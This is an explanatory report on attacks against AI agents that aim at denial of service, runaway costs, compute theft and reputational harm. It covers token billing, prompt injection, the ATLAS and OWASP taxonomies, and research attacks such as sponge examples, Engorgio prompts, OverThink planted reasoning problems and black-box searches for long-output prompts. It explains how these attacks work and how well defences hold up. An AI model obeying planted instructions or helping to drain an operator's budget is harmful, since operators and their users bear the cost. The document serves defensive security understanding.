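# Denial of service, reputational harm and compute theft as attacker goals against AI agents

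## How a deployed agent works and who pays for it

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, so that the model can call tools and act on the results. A tool is any operation the software can carry out for the model, such as looking up an order, searching the web or sending an email. Companies use agents to answer customers, write code and handle paperwork. The person or organisation that deploys an agent is its operator. The operator pays for the agent, and the public associates the agent with the operator. Many operators rent the model from a provider such as Anthropic or OpenAI, which charges by the amount of text the model processes. An attacker can therefore target the data an agent can reach, but can also try to make the agent unavailable, run up the operator's bill or get the agent to say something in public that harms the operator's reputation.

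### One request, from question to answer

Anthropic's guide *Customer support agent* shows developers how to build a small agent for a fictional car insurer called Acme. The agent has one tool, which takes the driver's age and the car's make, model, year and mileage, and returns a monthly premium.

Suppose a customer types in those details and asks for a quote. The message goes first to the host, the software around the model. The host assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives in this call. Acme's context starts with a description of the agent's role, facts about the company's policies and opening hours, some sample conversations, rules (including one against promises the agent has no authority to make) and a description of the quote tool. The conversation so far follows, ending with the customer's two lines.

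The host sends all of this to the provider and receives the model's output. If the customer had asked about opening hours, the model would output an ordinary sentence for the host to display. A quote needs a price that isn't in the context, so the model instead outputs a structured request that names the quote tool and fills in the five details. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that the model "never runs anything on its own". The host runs the calculation, adds the request and the result to the context, and calls the model again. This time the model outputs a sentence containing the premium, which the host shows to the customer.

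Longer jobs follow the same pattern. The host keeps running tools and calling the model until the model returns output with no tool request. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes fixing a failing software test, which takes four calls, and notes that a complex task can chain dozens of tool calls. The developer kit it documents sets no default limit on the number of rounds or their cost, so an operator who wants a limit has to set one.

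The host resends the earlier conversation, including tool replies, with each new call. Some providers store the conversation so the host needn't resend it. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Persistent Billable State* that even then the old text can enter the model's input and be billed, so cost can grow faster than the number of calls. Anthropic's kit replaces older messages with a summary only when the context nears the model's maximum size.

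### Tokens, prices and a small bill

Providers count text in tokens, which average about four characters, or three-quarters of an English word, according to Anthropic's *Pricing*. An average web page is about 2,500 tokens and a research paper is about 125,000.

Model providers charge separately for input and output tokens. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5, one of the models Anthropic suggests for support chat, cost $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. The stronger Claude Fable 5.2 costs twice as much for both, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Prices differ widely even within one company. OpenAI's *Pricing* for September 2026 listed the small GPT-5.6 Luna at $0.20 and $1.20, and GPT-6 Astra at $10 and $50. For all four models, an output token costs five or six times as much as an input token. Some tools cost extra, and both companies charge $10 per thousand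 web searches on top of the token charges.

If the operator turns on caching, the provider keeps recently processed text ready for reuse. When the agent sends the same text again, the provider charges 5% of the usual input price on Opus 5.5 and 10% on many other models. Acme's unchanging instructions would qualify for this discount, but a new message or tool reply would not qualify the first time the model processes it.

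Many current models generate working text, known as reasoning tokens, before the answer. OpenAI hides the raw text but bills it as output. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* puts the amount at a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, depending on the problem. In its sample usage record, 1,024 of 1,186 output tokens are reasoning. The operator can read the count afterwards but can't guess it from the length of the answer. If a call hits its output limit while the model is still reasoning, the operator still pays and may get no visible answer.

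Here is what Acme's quote might cost at $4 and $20 per million tokens. The token counts are illustrative and assume that nothing is cached and that the host leaves the hidden reasoning out of the second call's context.

| | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First call: the model requests the quote tool | 3,000 | 500, including 400 of reasoning | $0.0220 |
| Second call: the model answers the customer | 3,200 | 300, including 150 of reasoning | $0.0188 |
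| Total | 6,200 | 800 | $0.0408 |

The second call has 200 more input tokens because it includes the tool request and the tool's reply. The exchange costs about four cents, and ten thousand such exchanges a day would cost $408 a day.

The customer typed perhaps 40 tokens and the operator paid for 7,000, so most of the bill depends on things other than the length of the question. The same exchange would have cost 54 cents if the tool's reply had been as long as a research paper, or 43 cents if the model had used 20,000 tokens on reasoning before requesting the tool. The customer could have received the same one-line answer in either case. Anthropic's sample host limits each call to 2,048 output tokens, which would prevent the long reasoning but not the long tool reply.

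### Keys, quotas and the monthly invoice

To know whom to bill, the provider issues the operator an API key, a secret string that the host sends with every request in place of a username and password. (An API, or application programming interface, is the channel through which one program makes requests of another.) The key lets the host make requests without a human logging in, but this also means that anyone who copies the key can use it, and the provider will charge the operator's account for their requests.

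Providers also give each account a quota, which limits how fast it can use the service. Under Anthropic's *Rate limits*, an organisation on the lowest standard tier can send Opus 5.5 up to 4,000 requests and 2 million input tokens a minute, and receive up to 400,000 output tokens a minute. The quota refills continuously, but when it runs out, the provider returns errors until more is available. It covers the whole organisation, so unless the operator divides it up, Acme's customers and its own programmers share one quota for each model, and one heavy user can shut out the rest.

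A quota limits how fast an account can use a model, but not the total cost. An account that used its full allowance of Opus 5.5 at the prices above would run up $16 a minute, or $960 an hour. Only a spending cap limits the total, because the host or provider stops further calls once the cost reaches the cap.

How soon an operator discovers theft depends on how it pays. Anthropic sells credit in advance to some customers. Customers who buy Claude through Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud marketplace pay in arrears. Anthropic reports their usage to the marketplace every hour, and the invoice follows later. Unit 42, the threat-research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, argues that billing in arrears hides theft because the victim may notice nothing until the thief has used an enormous number of tokens. Palo Alto Networks sells products against this problem, but the billing terms alone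 support the argument. However, operators can discover theft before the invoice arrives by checking their usage in Anthropic's online console or setting an alert.

### Tools that other people run

Acme wrote its own quote tool, but an operator can also connect tools that belong to somebody else, usually through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking agents to outside tools. An MCP server is a program that offers tools, and it may run on the operator's own machine or on a stranger's. According to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), monthly downloads of the protocol's developer kits had passed 400 million in July 2026, four times the figure at the start of the year, and the directory for Claude listed more than 950 MCP servers.

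MCP is designed so that the full conversation stays with the host and each server receives only the information it needs for its own job. This is a sensible way to protect data, but it doesn't limit cost. MCP also recommends checking that a structured reply matches a declared format, but as Zhang and colleagues observe, a reply that matches can still be very long or contain wording that leads the model to call the tool again. One-time approval of a tool establishes which server will reply, but the replies can change later.

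### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text placed where a model will read it and written so that the model treats it as an instruction. It works because the model receives everything in its context as one sequence of tokens. Acme's sample code is an unusually clear example, because it puts the company's product facts and its rules for the agent in the first message of the conversation, in the same kind of slot that later holds what the customer writes.

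The name "prompt injection" recalls SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the commands and the user's data separately. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains why that remedy doesn't carry over. Developers can label some text as data, train a model to give priority to instructions from the right source, or screen for suspicious text, but the underlying technology still doesn't separate instructions from data. The NCSC therefore thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is, as ITPro reports in *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*. Defences can still make attacks rarer, but an operator shouldn't rely on a sentence in the agent's rules to protect its money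 or reputation.

An attacker can deliver an injection directly or indirectly. In a direct injection, the attacker is the user and types a chat message meant to override the operator's rules. In an indirect injection, the attacker plants the text in something the agent will read, such as a web page, an email, a shared document or a tool's reply. The user may then be an innocent customer, and the attacker never has to contact the agent.

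Someone can waste an operator's money without injection, simply by asking a great many long questions. The security organisation OWASP publishes a list of the ten main risks for language-model applications. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that the 2026 edition puts prompt injection first and has a separate entry for unbounded consumption, meaning unchecked use of the model.

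### Who can reach an agent

Anyone, including an attacker, can send messages to an agent that serves the public. The attacker can write anything, repeat it, and open as many conversations as the operator allows, but normally can't see the operator's instructions or choose the agent's tools. The public has no direct access to an agent that serves only a company's own staff.

Someone who writes a web page that the agent reads needs no account with the operator and may not know that the operator exists. Acme's agent is safe from such people because it reads only customers' messages and the output of its own price calculator. If it had web search or an email inbox, anyone who can publish a page or send an email could put text into its context.

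A tool's supplier, or anyone who has broken into the supplier's systems, has a stronger position. Zhang and colleagues describe an attacker who sees each request the agent sends to the tool, writes the reply, and can adjust the next reply based on what happened. The attacker has no API key, can't run code on the host, and can't change the user's task or the operator's budget settings. Zhang and colleagues don't estimate how often real attackers take this route or what would motivate them to.

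Someone with a stolen key sends requests straight to the provider, bypassing the agent, so none of the host's controls apply, including Acme's rules and its 2,048-token limit. The account's quota still applies, as does any spending cap the provider enforces. Those limits may fail too if the thief also has a developer's login because, according to Unit 42, intruders with privileged accounts can create new keys, remove billing limits and switch off usage alerts.

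Apart from data, these attackers have four goals. Denial of service stops the agent from doing useful work for its users. Denial of wallet makes the operator pay for useless work, even if the service stays up. Attackers cause reputational harm by getting the agent to say or do something that embarrasses its operator. In compute theft, attackers use the operator's paid computing or model access for their own purposes.

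## How these goals differ from data theft

A data thief succeeds once a secret leaves the operator's control. The other four goals have different tests of success, and many defences against data theft do little against them.

### What each attacker wants

A denial-of-service attack on Acme, the fictional car insurer, succeeds if customers can't get a quote. The attacker benefits only indirectly, if at all, for example as a competitor or extortionist. Acme's bill may even fall, because a crashed agent makes no model calls.

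A denial-of-wallet attack aims to make the operator's bill as large as possible. The attacker receives nothing, and does best if the agent stays up, because the charges stop when it goes down.

A compute thief wants finished work or model access to resell, and gains directly by getting it without paying. The operator's loss is a by-product, which the thief would prefer the operator never notice.

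To harm the operator's reputation, an attacker needs customers or the wider public to see the agent's output and blame the operator for it. An offensive reply that only the attacker sees does not harm the operator's reputation.

### How the standard catalogues sort these attacks

MITRE, an American research non-profit, maintains *ATLAS* (2020), a widely used public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. *ATLAS* divides attacks into tactics (what the attacker is trying to achieve at a given stage) and techniques (how the attacker does it). It lists stealing data under a tactic called Exfiltration, and disrupting AI systems or eroding confidence in them under another called Impact.

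The nearest ATLAS entry to denial of wallet is Cost Harvesting, in which the attacker drives a victim's AI service beyond its normal load in order to raise its costs. MITRE added three sub-techniques in March 2026:

- Excessive Queries means sending a great many ordinary requests.
- Resource-Intensive Queries means sending fewer but costlier ones, such as requests for extremely long outputs. MITRE notes that these may be harder to detect and block.
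- Agentic Resource Consumption applies only to agents. The attacker uses prompt injection or poisoned tool data to make the agent run unnecessary tool calls, or delegate tasks to itself over and over.

MITRE contrasts Cost Harvesting with resource hijacking, where attackers use the victim's computing for their own purposes. The same distinction separates denial of wallet from compute theft. Resource hijacking is older than AI agents. MITRE's *Resource Hijacking* (2019), from a sister catalogue of attacks on computer systems in general, lists cryptocurrency mining and selling network bandwidth as examples. MITRE warns that preventive controls can't easily stop resource hijacking because it abuses ordinary system features.

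Denial of service has its own entry, which covers floods of requests and inputs crafted to need heavy, useless computation. An attacker could use the same inputs for Cost Harvesting, so the two entries differ only in the attacker's intention. Reputational Harm falls under External Harms, which covers damage outside the system that the attacker has reached. MITRE defines Reputational Harm as a decline in public perception of and trust in organisations, and gives scandals and false impersonations as examples.

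The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) classifies attacks by which property of the system the attacker violates. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues set out its taxonomy in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025). In a presentation, Vassilev defines an availability breakdown as disrupting timely and reliable access to a model, and an integrity violation as causing incorrect output. Data theft belongs to the third category, privacy compromise. Cisco explains that NIST adds a fourth category, misuse, for models that generate content.

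Denial of service is an availability breakdown. Reputational harm could be an integrity violation if the agent says something false, or misuse if it says something its operator forbids. Denial of wallet fits none of the four categories well, because an agent can run up an enormous bill while staying available, answering correctly, protecting confidential data and following its operator's rules.

OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* (2025) instead groups attacks by the operator's weakness. OWASP argues that attackers who want to disrupt a service, drain its owner's money or clone a model's behaviour all depend on an application that lets users run the model without control. This grouping is the most practical for someone deciding what to fix, because one set of limits works against several goals. It is less useful to an investigator who wants to know whether a flood of requests was meant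 for theft or disruption.

### What each attack requires

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to content that an attacker could have written, and the ability to send information out. Willison gives the example of a GitHub MCP server that met all three conditions by itself. It could read public issues that an attacker might have filed, read private code, and create proposed changes that carried the private material out.

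Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Parasites in the Toolchain*, break this kind of theft into three steps. The agent reads planted text, uses one tool to collect private files or messages, and uses another to send them to an address the attacker controls. If any step fails, the attacker gets nothing. Each tool may be legitimate. Zhao and colleagues examined 12,230 tools on 1,360 MCP servers and found 1,062 (8.7%) that an attacker could exploit in such a chain.

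To exhaust an agent's resources, an attacker needs only some influence over its work, which might come from a planted instruction, a hidden task in a tool's reply, or a long series of questions. The attack works even if the agent can't read anything private or send anything out, because the operator owes money as soon as the model has processed the text.

An attacker who wants to steal compute needs a way to collect the results but doesn't need the operator's private data. In a public chat, the agent's ordinary replies contain the results. An attacker who steals an API key has taken one secret but needs no others, and receives the results directly from the provider.

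To harm a reputation, an attacker needs to influence what the agent says and get other people to see it. A user of a public chat can reach them by posting a screenshot. An agent that posts on social media or writes to customers already has an audience.

Acme's agent holds no customer records, and its only tool calculates a price. It is safe from data theft by Willison's test. But anyone can send it thousands of questions, try to get free programming help from it, or goad it into a tasteless remark about car crashes and publish the result.

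Willison calls that last attack jailbreaking and regards it as a separate problem from prompt injection. He complains that developers who confuse the two dismiss both, because they don't think it is their problem if a model embarrasses its vendor. An operator such as Acme can't take that view, since the public will associate the remark with Acme.

### Which defences carry over

Vendors have usually fixed data-theft flaws by blocking the route by which data leaves the system. Willison writes in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* that this route is generally the easiest of the attack's conditions to remove without making the system far less useful. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* describes an optional ChatGPT setting that takes this approach. The setting restricts browsing to stored copies of web pages and turns off several features, including agent mode and deep research, so that stolen data has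 fewer ways to leave.

OpenAI acknowledges that planted text can still reach the model and cause an incorrect answer, which may be enough for an attacker who wants to damage a reputation. The setting probably helps against denial of wallet by accident, because the long-running features it turns off are likely to be among the most expensive.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's conditions. Meta recommends that an unsupervised agent have at most two of three properties in a session: processing untrustworthy input, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change state or communicate externally. Changing state means altering something such as a booking or a file, so the rule covers unwanted actions as well as theft.

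Meta says that an injection will have "no meaningful impact" on an agent without sensitive access. But one of its examples is a research assistant that fills in forms and sends large numbers of requests to arbitrary web addresses, and an attacker who could steer that assistant could waste a good deal of money. Willison, commenting as simonw (2025) in *New prompt injection papers*, raised a related objection, arguing that untrustworthy input and the ability to change state can cause harm without any private data.

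The objection is stronger for denial of wallet, because processing untrustworthy input is enough to expose an agent to it. Acme's agent has only that one property and is still exposed. Meta does state that the rule is meant for the most serious consequences of prompt injection and isn't sufficient against lesser ones, such as misinformation in a reply.

Blocking untrusted input would protect the operator's money as well as its data, but a public support agent has to read messages from customers it can't trust. Making the agent better at ignoring planted instructions is more realistic. Willison describes a test that Anthropic commissioned from the evaluation company Trajectory Labs, in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models. The models were running in a mode of Anthropic's coding agent that decides whether to allow each action. This resistance should also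 stop many injections meant to waste money. It wouldn't stop a customer who sends ten thousand ordinary questions or a thief who uses a stolen key, since neither relies on injection.

Human approval protects less well against these goals than against data theft. In another Anthropic study that Willison describes, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among the agent's requests for permission, and only 13.6% refused it. An attack on the operator's budget can consist entirely of harmless-looking requests, which a reviewer has even less reason to refuse. An attacker can also use the approval requests themselves to waste reviewers' time, and ATLAS has an entry for swamping an agent's human reviewers with trivial actions for this purpose.

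A daily token limit restrains most kinds of overuse, but a data thief may need only one short message to get a password out. Limits still help after a theft if the stolen secret gives access to something the operator pays for. Willison therefore advises that any credentials a coding agent can see should belong to accounts that have strict spending limits and are separate from the systems customers use.

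### The goals side by side

The table gives typical cases, and individual attacks will vary.

| Goal | Access needed | Visible signs | Speed | Can the operator undo the harm? | Unit of loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data theft | Private data, untrusted input and a way out | Often none, or an odd outgoing message | Seconds, since one message can be enough | No, although it can replace a leaked key | Secrets or records exposed |
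| Denial of service | Ability to send requests or influence the agent's work | Errors, delays and complaints | Seconds to minutes | Mostly, once the attack ends | Hours of lost service, tasks left undone |
| Denial of wallet | Ability to send requests or influence the agent's work | Costs that rise faster than useful results | Minutes to weeks | Only if the provider waives the charge | Money |
| Compute theft | A stolen key, or an agent that will do unrelated work | Unfamiliar models, regions, hours or subjects | Minutes to months | It can cut off access, but may still owe the money | Money and quota |
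| Reputational harm | Influence over the output, and an audience | Public posts and press coverage | One reply, then as fast as people share it | It can apologise, but copies remain | Trust and custom |

### Harm that appears only in the total

Suppose an attacker sends Acme's agent ten thousand polite questions about car insurance and gets a correct answer to each. No single message contains anything that a filter checking them one at a time should block, but together they cost $408 at the illustrative prices.

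Counting requests isn't enough either. If the attacker could make each exchange include a tool reply as long as a research paper, each would cost about 54 cents instead of four, and about 755 exchanges would reach the same total. Acme would have to add up the cost for each customer and each task. Even then, an attacker with many accounts could keep each total low.

A large total doesn't prove that anyone is attacking, since Acme might have recently advertised on television. It is more useful to compare the cost with the results, such as the number of quotes that lead to a policy.

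Stolen access poses the same difficulty. Shivam (2026) reports in *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* that, according to the security company CrowdStrike, single requests to a cloud account can look legitimate, but their speed, frequency and context reveal the attack. The warning signs Shivam lists include unusual models, unfamiliar regions and activity outside business hours. None of these is suspicious by itself in a company with staff in several countries.

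A single action can be a complete data theft, such as an email that sends a customer's file to a stranger. Reputational harm is similar, because one reply can do the damage. Checking outputs one at a time therefore makes more sense against these two goals than against denial of service or compute theft.

### When the goals overlap

Attackers can pursue more than one goal, and stealing data can be the first step in stealing compute. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, the agent sends the attacker a configuration file containing API keys, which the attacker could then use at the owner's expense.

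Compute theft can also expose data. Willison describes an attack by the security company PromptArmor in which an agent uploaded its user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account, where the attacker could later retrieve them with the account's key. Someone who stole an operator's key might likewise be able to read files stored in the operator's account, depending on what the provider keeps and what the key permits.

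CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) describes two cases, probably unconnected, in which attackers targeted similar weaknesses in AI-related server software for different ends. One attacker tried to collect sensitive configuration data, and the other installed a program to mine cryptocurrency. An attacker can also pursue two goals at once, and MITRE notes that disruption can provide cover for a breach of confidentiality.

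Floods of requests are the hardest cases to classify. In May 2026 an intruder used a stolen cloud credential to send nearly 200,000 requests to a model service in two minutes. CrowdStrike judged that most probably came from the intruder's own customers, because they varied widely in length and in the models they called. Thousands of identical, pointless requests would have suggested sabotage. Theft and sabotage might affect the victim similarly, since THE Journal's *Cloud Crime on the Rise as Attackers Exploit Trust* (2026) lists charges, exhausted quotas and disrupted operations among the possible results of compute theft.

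How well a response works depends on the attacker's goal. If a spending cap shuts the account off, a compute thief has to find another victim, but an attacker who wanted the agent to stop working has succeeded.

### How often, and how serious

CrowdStrike used ATLAS to classify the AI-related techniques it observed between July 2025 and June 2026. Techniques for gaining access to a model made up 16% of the total, and Impact techniques made up 8%. Cost Harvesting was the most common Impact technique.

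These figures are weaker evidence about attacks on agents than they appear. The total includes both attacks on AI systems and operations in which attackers only used AI as a tool, for example to write commands. CrowdStrike reports shares of techniques, but not the number of victims or the size of their losses. It also gives no share for data theft to compare with the 8%.

It also illustrates Cost Harvesting with LLMjacking, which is compute theft through stolen credentials or unprotected model servers. MITRE puts using a victim's resources for the attacker's own purposes in a different category, so the 8% can't show how often attackers aimed only to run up a victim's bill. In the July 2026 version of ATLAS, MITRE still graded Cost Harvesting as "Feasible", but graded Denial of AI Service and Reputational Harm as "Demonstrated" and several data-theft techniques as "Realized". The Cost Harvesting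 grade may be out of date, but it fits the view that most of what CrowdStrike saw was compute theft.

OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that people connect to their messaging apps. Its maintainers' *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)* rates resource exhaustion as high in likelihood and medium in impact, for a high overall risk and the second-highest priority. Data theft through the agent's web-fetching tool has the same overall risk and priority, but with medium likelihood and high impact. Credential theft by a malicious add-on ranks above both, as a critical risk.

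OpenClaw's *Impact (AML.TA0011)* lists no existing protection against resource exhaustion and recommends cost budgets and a limit on each sender's request rate. For reputation damage, it lists only the model provider's content policies. The maintainers call the remaining risk medium and leave reputation damage out of the main ranking. They also file both threats under the ATLAS technique Erode AI Model Integrity, although ATLAS has closer entries for each. A researcher who searched published threat models for Cost Harvesting would therefore miss OpenClaw's.

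## Making a single model call slow and expensive

Attacks that run up a victim's bill began before AI agents, in cloud computing, where customers rent machines and pay for what they use. Idziorek and Tannian (2011), in *Exploiting Cloud Utility Models for Profit and Ruin*, described an attack they called fraudulent resource consumption, in which an attacker keeps using a cloud-hosted service to raise its owner's running costs. Idziorek (2012), in a dissertation with the same title, explains that the owner owes the cloud provider for this use whether or not it was in good faith. The attacker might repeatedly download a site's pages over a long period. Defences built to stop floods did little against this, because the attacker never tries to knock the site offline.

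### Many cheap requests or a few costly ones

*Denial of Wallet* (Kelly, Glavin and Barrett, 2021) is the first academic analysis of the attack under its present name, which OWASP had already used. It covers serverless computing, in which a developer uploads a small program and the cloud provider runs a copy whenever a request arrives, charging for the time each copy runs. A flood of requests that would crash an ordinary server makes a serverless provider start more copies, so the site stays up and the owner's bill grows.

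An attacker can also run up this bill with many requests that each cost little. Kelly and colleagues calculated that 1,000 machines, each sending 2,000 requests an hour, would cost the owner about $40,000 a month. Each machine would send a request only about every two seconds, so a limit on requests from one address might well allow it. They based the estimate on providers' price lists, not a real attack, and knew of no publicly recorded case.

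An attacker can instead send fewer requests that each use more computing time. Kelly and colleagues uploaded pictures to a program that shrinks them to thumbnails. A 540-by-540-pixel picture took 242 milliseconds, and an 8,640-by-8,640-pixel one took 9,886 milliseconds, about 41 times as long. Limiting the number of requests doesn't address this difference, so the developer would have to limit the picture size or the running time.

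Kelly and colleagues also point out that limits can turn a denial of wallet into a denial of service, a drawback they have with language models too.

Other researchers have since studied the subject. *A Comprehensive Review of Denial of Wallet Attacks in Serverless Architectures* (2025) started from 30 peer-reviewed publications.

### What one call can cost

A language model resembles the thumbnail program, except that input size is a poor guide to how long the work will take. *ThinkTrap* (Li, Wang et al., 2025) describes two stages. The model first processes the whole input in one pass, then generates the output one token at a time, with another pass for each new token. It stops when it generates a special end-of-text token or reaches an output limit set by the operator or provider. Nobody knows before the call how many passes there will be, especially if the model generates reasoning tokens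 first.

Leaving aside discounts for cached text and charges for tools, the cost of one call is:

cost = (input tokens × input price) + (output tokens × output price)

An output limit of M tokens puts a ceiling on the second part:

cost ≤ (input tokens × input price) + (M × output price)

Acme's first call in the earlier example used 3,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens. It cost 2.2 cents, at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. The table shows the maximum cost of the same call if an attacker lengthens the output.

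| Output limit (tokens) | Highest possible cost | Multiple of the normal 2.2 cents |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 3.2 cents | 1.5 |
| 2,048 (Anthropic's sample host) | 5.3 cents | 2.4 |
| 4,096 | 9.4 cents | 4.3 |
| 32,768 | 66.7 cents | 30 |

A low output limit can also cut off the answer to an honest customer's difficult question, and an output limit doesn't restrict input length or the number of calls. *Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) notes that an attack spread over n calls can use up to n times the per-call limit.

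### Sponge examples and Engorgio

In *Sponge Examples*, Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020) published what they believe was the first denial-of-service attack on the machine-learning part of a system. A sponge example is an input designed to make a model use as much time or energy as possible. To find these inputs, they started with a pool of random inputs, measured how much time or energy each one used, combined and altered the tenth that used the most, and repeated the process.

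For language models, the search found inputs that split into more tokens and inputs that led to longer outputs. Models split unfamiliar strings into more tokens than ordinary words, so one typing error in "athazagoraphobia" raises its count from four tokens to seven.

Shumailov and colleagues tested attack inputs on translation and language-understanding models, comparing them with natural text of the same length. With full knowledge of a model's internal workings, they raised its energy use and response time by up to about 30 times. Inputs developed against one translation model and used unchanged on others increased them by only about two or three times.

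They also attacked Microsoft's commercial Azure translator, for which they could measure only response times. A 50-character input raised the response time from one millisecond to six seconds. The factor of 6,000 is so high largely because the baseline is tiny, so the six-second delay is a better guide to what a user would notice. As a defence, they propose working out the most time or energy that a legitimate input could need and enforcing that as a limit.

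Later chatbots tolerate odd spellings better and have a different internal design, which weakened these attacks. In *An Engorgio Prompt Makes Large Language Model Babble On*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) targeted the end-of-text token directly. They needed full access to the model, including its numerical weights. Their program repeatedly adjusted a 32-token prompt to lower the probability of the end-of-text token at every position in the text. The prompts look like nonsense to a human reader.

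They tested 13 open models, with between 125 million and 30 billion parameters, and compared the results with those from ordinary prompts. Outputs grew to roughly 2 to 13 times the usual length. The output limit, which the operator sets, explains much of this range. On a model called Samantha, the average text (counting the short prompt) grew from 232 tokens to 944 when the limit was 1,024, a factor of four. With a limit of 4,096, it grew from 314 tokens to 3,952, a factor of almost 13. In both cases the model ran nearly to the limit.

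The attack was weaker when the model chose its words more randomly, with Samantha's average output falling from 944 tokens to 406. Dong and colleagues also tried to catch nonsense with a filter that rejects text to which a language model assigns low probability. The filter rejected too many genuine messages to be usable, because real users also write strange things.

### Planting a problem for a reasoning model

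An operator could keep Engorgio prompts away from its agent, or at least make them much harder to produce, by keeping the model's weights secret. *OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that requires neither the weights nor any contact with the agent. In this indirect prompt injection, the attacker edits something the agent will read, such as a web page or a file in a software project, to add a time-consuming problem and a reason for the model to solve it. The model works through the problem in its hidden reasoning and then answers the user's question as usual. The user has little reason to complain because the answer is correct, but the operator pays for the extra reasoning.

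The attacker needs a problem that takes the model a long time, which isn't necessarily one that people find hard. Three reasoning models used an average of 21,080 tokens on a Sudoku puzzle, but 8,923 on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Kumar and colleagues suggest that models spend longest on tasks with many small steps that they can check, because they try again after each failed check. To find the version of a problem that used the most reasoning tokens, they had a language model propose variants and measured each one. An attacker can run this search on a substitute for the target model. Variants developed on OpenAI's o1 increased DeepSeek-R1's reasoning by 12 times.

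In their largest test, Kumar and colleagues ran a general-purpose version of the attack on nine models. The baseline was the same model answering the same question with the clean text. The table gives average reasoning tokens for two of the models on two sets of factual questions, FreshQA and SQuAD.

| Model and question set | Clean text | With the planted problem | Amplification factor |
|---|---|---|---|
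| o1, FreshQA | 570 | 7,150 | 13 |
| o1, SQuAD | 160 | 7,440 | 46 |
| GPT-5, FreshQA | 560 | 3,610 | 6 |
| GPT-5, SQuAD | 150 | 2,940 | 20 |

o1 generated about 7,000 extra tokens in both cases. The factor is 46 for SQuAD and 13 for FreshQA because SQuAD questions are easier and take fewer tokens to begin with. At $20 per million output tokens, 7,000 extra tokens cost 14 cents. That is little for one answer, but every agent that reads the page may incur it, and the attacker pays for none of those calls. GPT-5's accuracy fell only slightly, from 84% to 80% on FreshQA and from 100% to 99% on SQuAD.

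Kumar and colleagues also planted problems in files read by three coding agents. The most effective place was a skill file, which contains instructions for a particular kind of task. Compared with clean runs, reasoning tokens rose 2.8 times in Claude Code, 4.3 times in Codex and 12.7 times in OpenCode, and the finished programs passed all their tests. Claude Code's output tokens rose by a larger factor than its reasoning tokens, from about 2,500 to 10,500, because it wrote extra files to solve the planted problem.

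The attack still works on better models. GPT-5 and the older o3-mini used about the same number of reasoning tokens on clean FreshQA pages, but under attack GPT-5 used 3,610 and o3-mini used 2,180. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, used 3,900 under attack, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A more capable model may keep working through a long problem that an older model would abandon.

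Three commercial or open-source filters for prompt injection and unsafe text flagged nothing, since a planning exercise or logic puzzle contains nothing forbidden. Kumar and colleagues also used GPT-4o to remove irrelevant material before the reasoning model saw it. This eliminated the extra reasoning when the attacker had tied the problem to the subject of the page, but accuracy fell from 60% to 30% because GPT-4o also removed useful facts. Against the general-purpose version of the attack, reasoning stayed at six times the baseline and accuracy fell to zero.

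Paraphrasing the text worked better. It cut reasoning to half the clean baseline for the general-purpose attack, with 50% accuracy, and to 1.5 times the baseline for the tailored one, with 40% accuracy. Kumar and colleagues call the existing defences largely ineffective, which understates this result. However, the FreshQA inputs averaged more than 7,000 tokens, so paraphrasing them could generate as many output tokens as the attack itself. It would make financial sense only with a much cheaper model.

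Some providers let developers set how much effort a model puts into reasoning. Kumar and colleagues suggest choosing the level from the user's question alone, before the model sees any outside text, so that a planted problem can't raise it. They didn't test the idea, but it seems promising for an agent that mostly answers simple questions.

### Finding a costly prompt through an ordinary account

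Li and colleagues showed that an attacker with only a paying customer's access can find prompts that produce very long outputs. Their program sends the model a 20-token prompt, counts the tokens in the reply, and uses the counts to choose the next prompts. There are too many combinations of 20 tokens to try them all, so the program searches a much smaller set of numerical patterns and converts each pattern into the nearest real tokens.

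Li and colleagues tested eight models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, with a limit of 4,096 output tokens. For four of the models, a search using 10,000 output tokens was enough to find a prompt whose response reached the limit. This cost about 2 cents for DeepSeek R1 and 10 cents for Gemini. The other models took up to 100,000 tokens. On nearly all the models, the method produced longer outputs than four earlier attacks, including sponge examples. Li and colleagues measured output as a share of the 4,096-token limit, not relative to the output from ordinary questions, so their results can't be compared with OverThink's amplification factors.

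The prompts don't transfer well between models. When Li and colleagues tried prompts made for one model on unrelated ones, most outputs stayed under 800 tokens. Models trained on the same example answers were more likely to share the weakness. An attacker would therefore usually have to repeat the search for each target, but the search is cheap enough that this is hardly an obstacle.

An attacker who sends such prompts from a paid account pays for the long replies. To make an operator pay instead, the attacker would have to send them through the operator's own agent, for example in Acme's public chat. Li and colleagues didn't test this. Acme's host would surround the 20 tokens with about 3,000 tokens of instructions and product facts, which might stop them from producing long replies. But the attacker could run the search against the agent itself, judging each attempt by the length of the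 visible reply.

### Delaying everyone else on the server

Long outputs can also harm other users of the same model server. The server handles a limited number of requests at once, and each unfinished request takes up memory because the server stores intermediate results for all the text so far.

Dong and colleagues measured the delay on a rented server running a small model. When one user in ten sent Engorgio prompts, normal requests waited much longer in the queue, although the model took no longer to process each one. The number of requests the server completed per minute fell to nearly zero.

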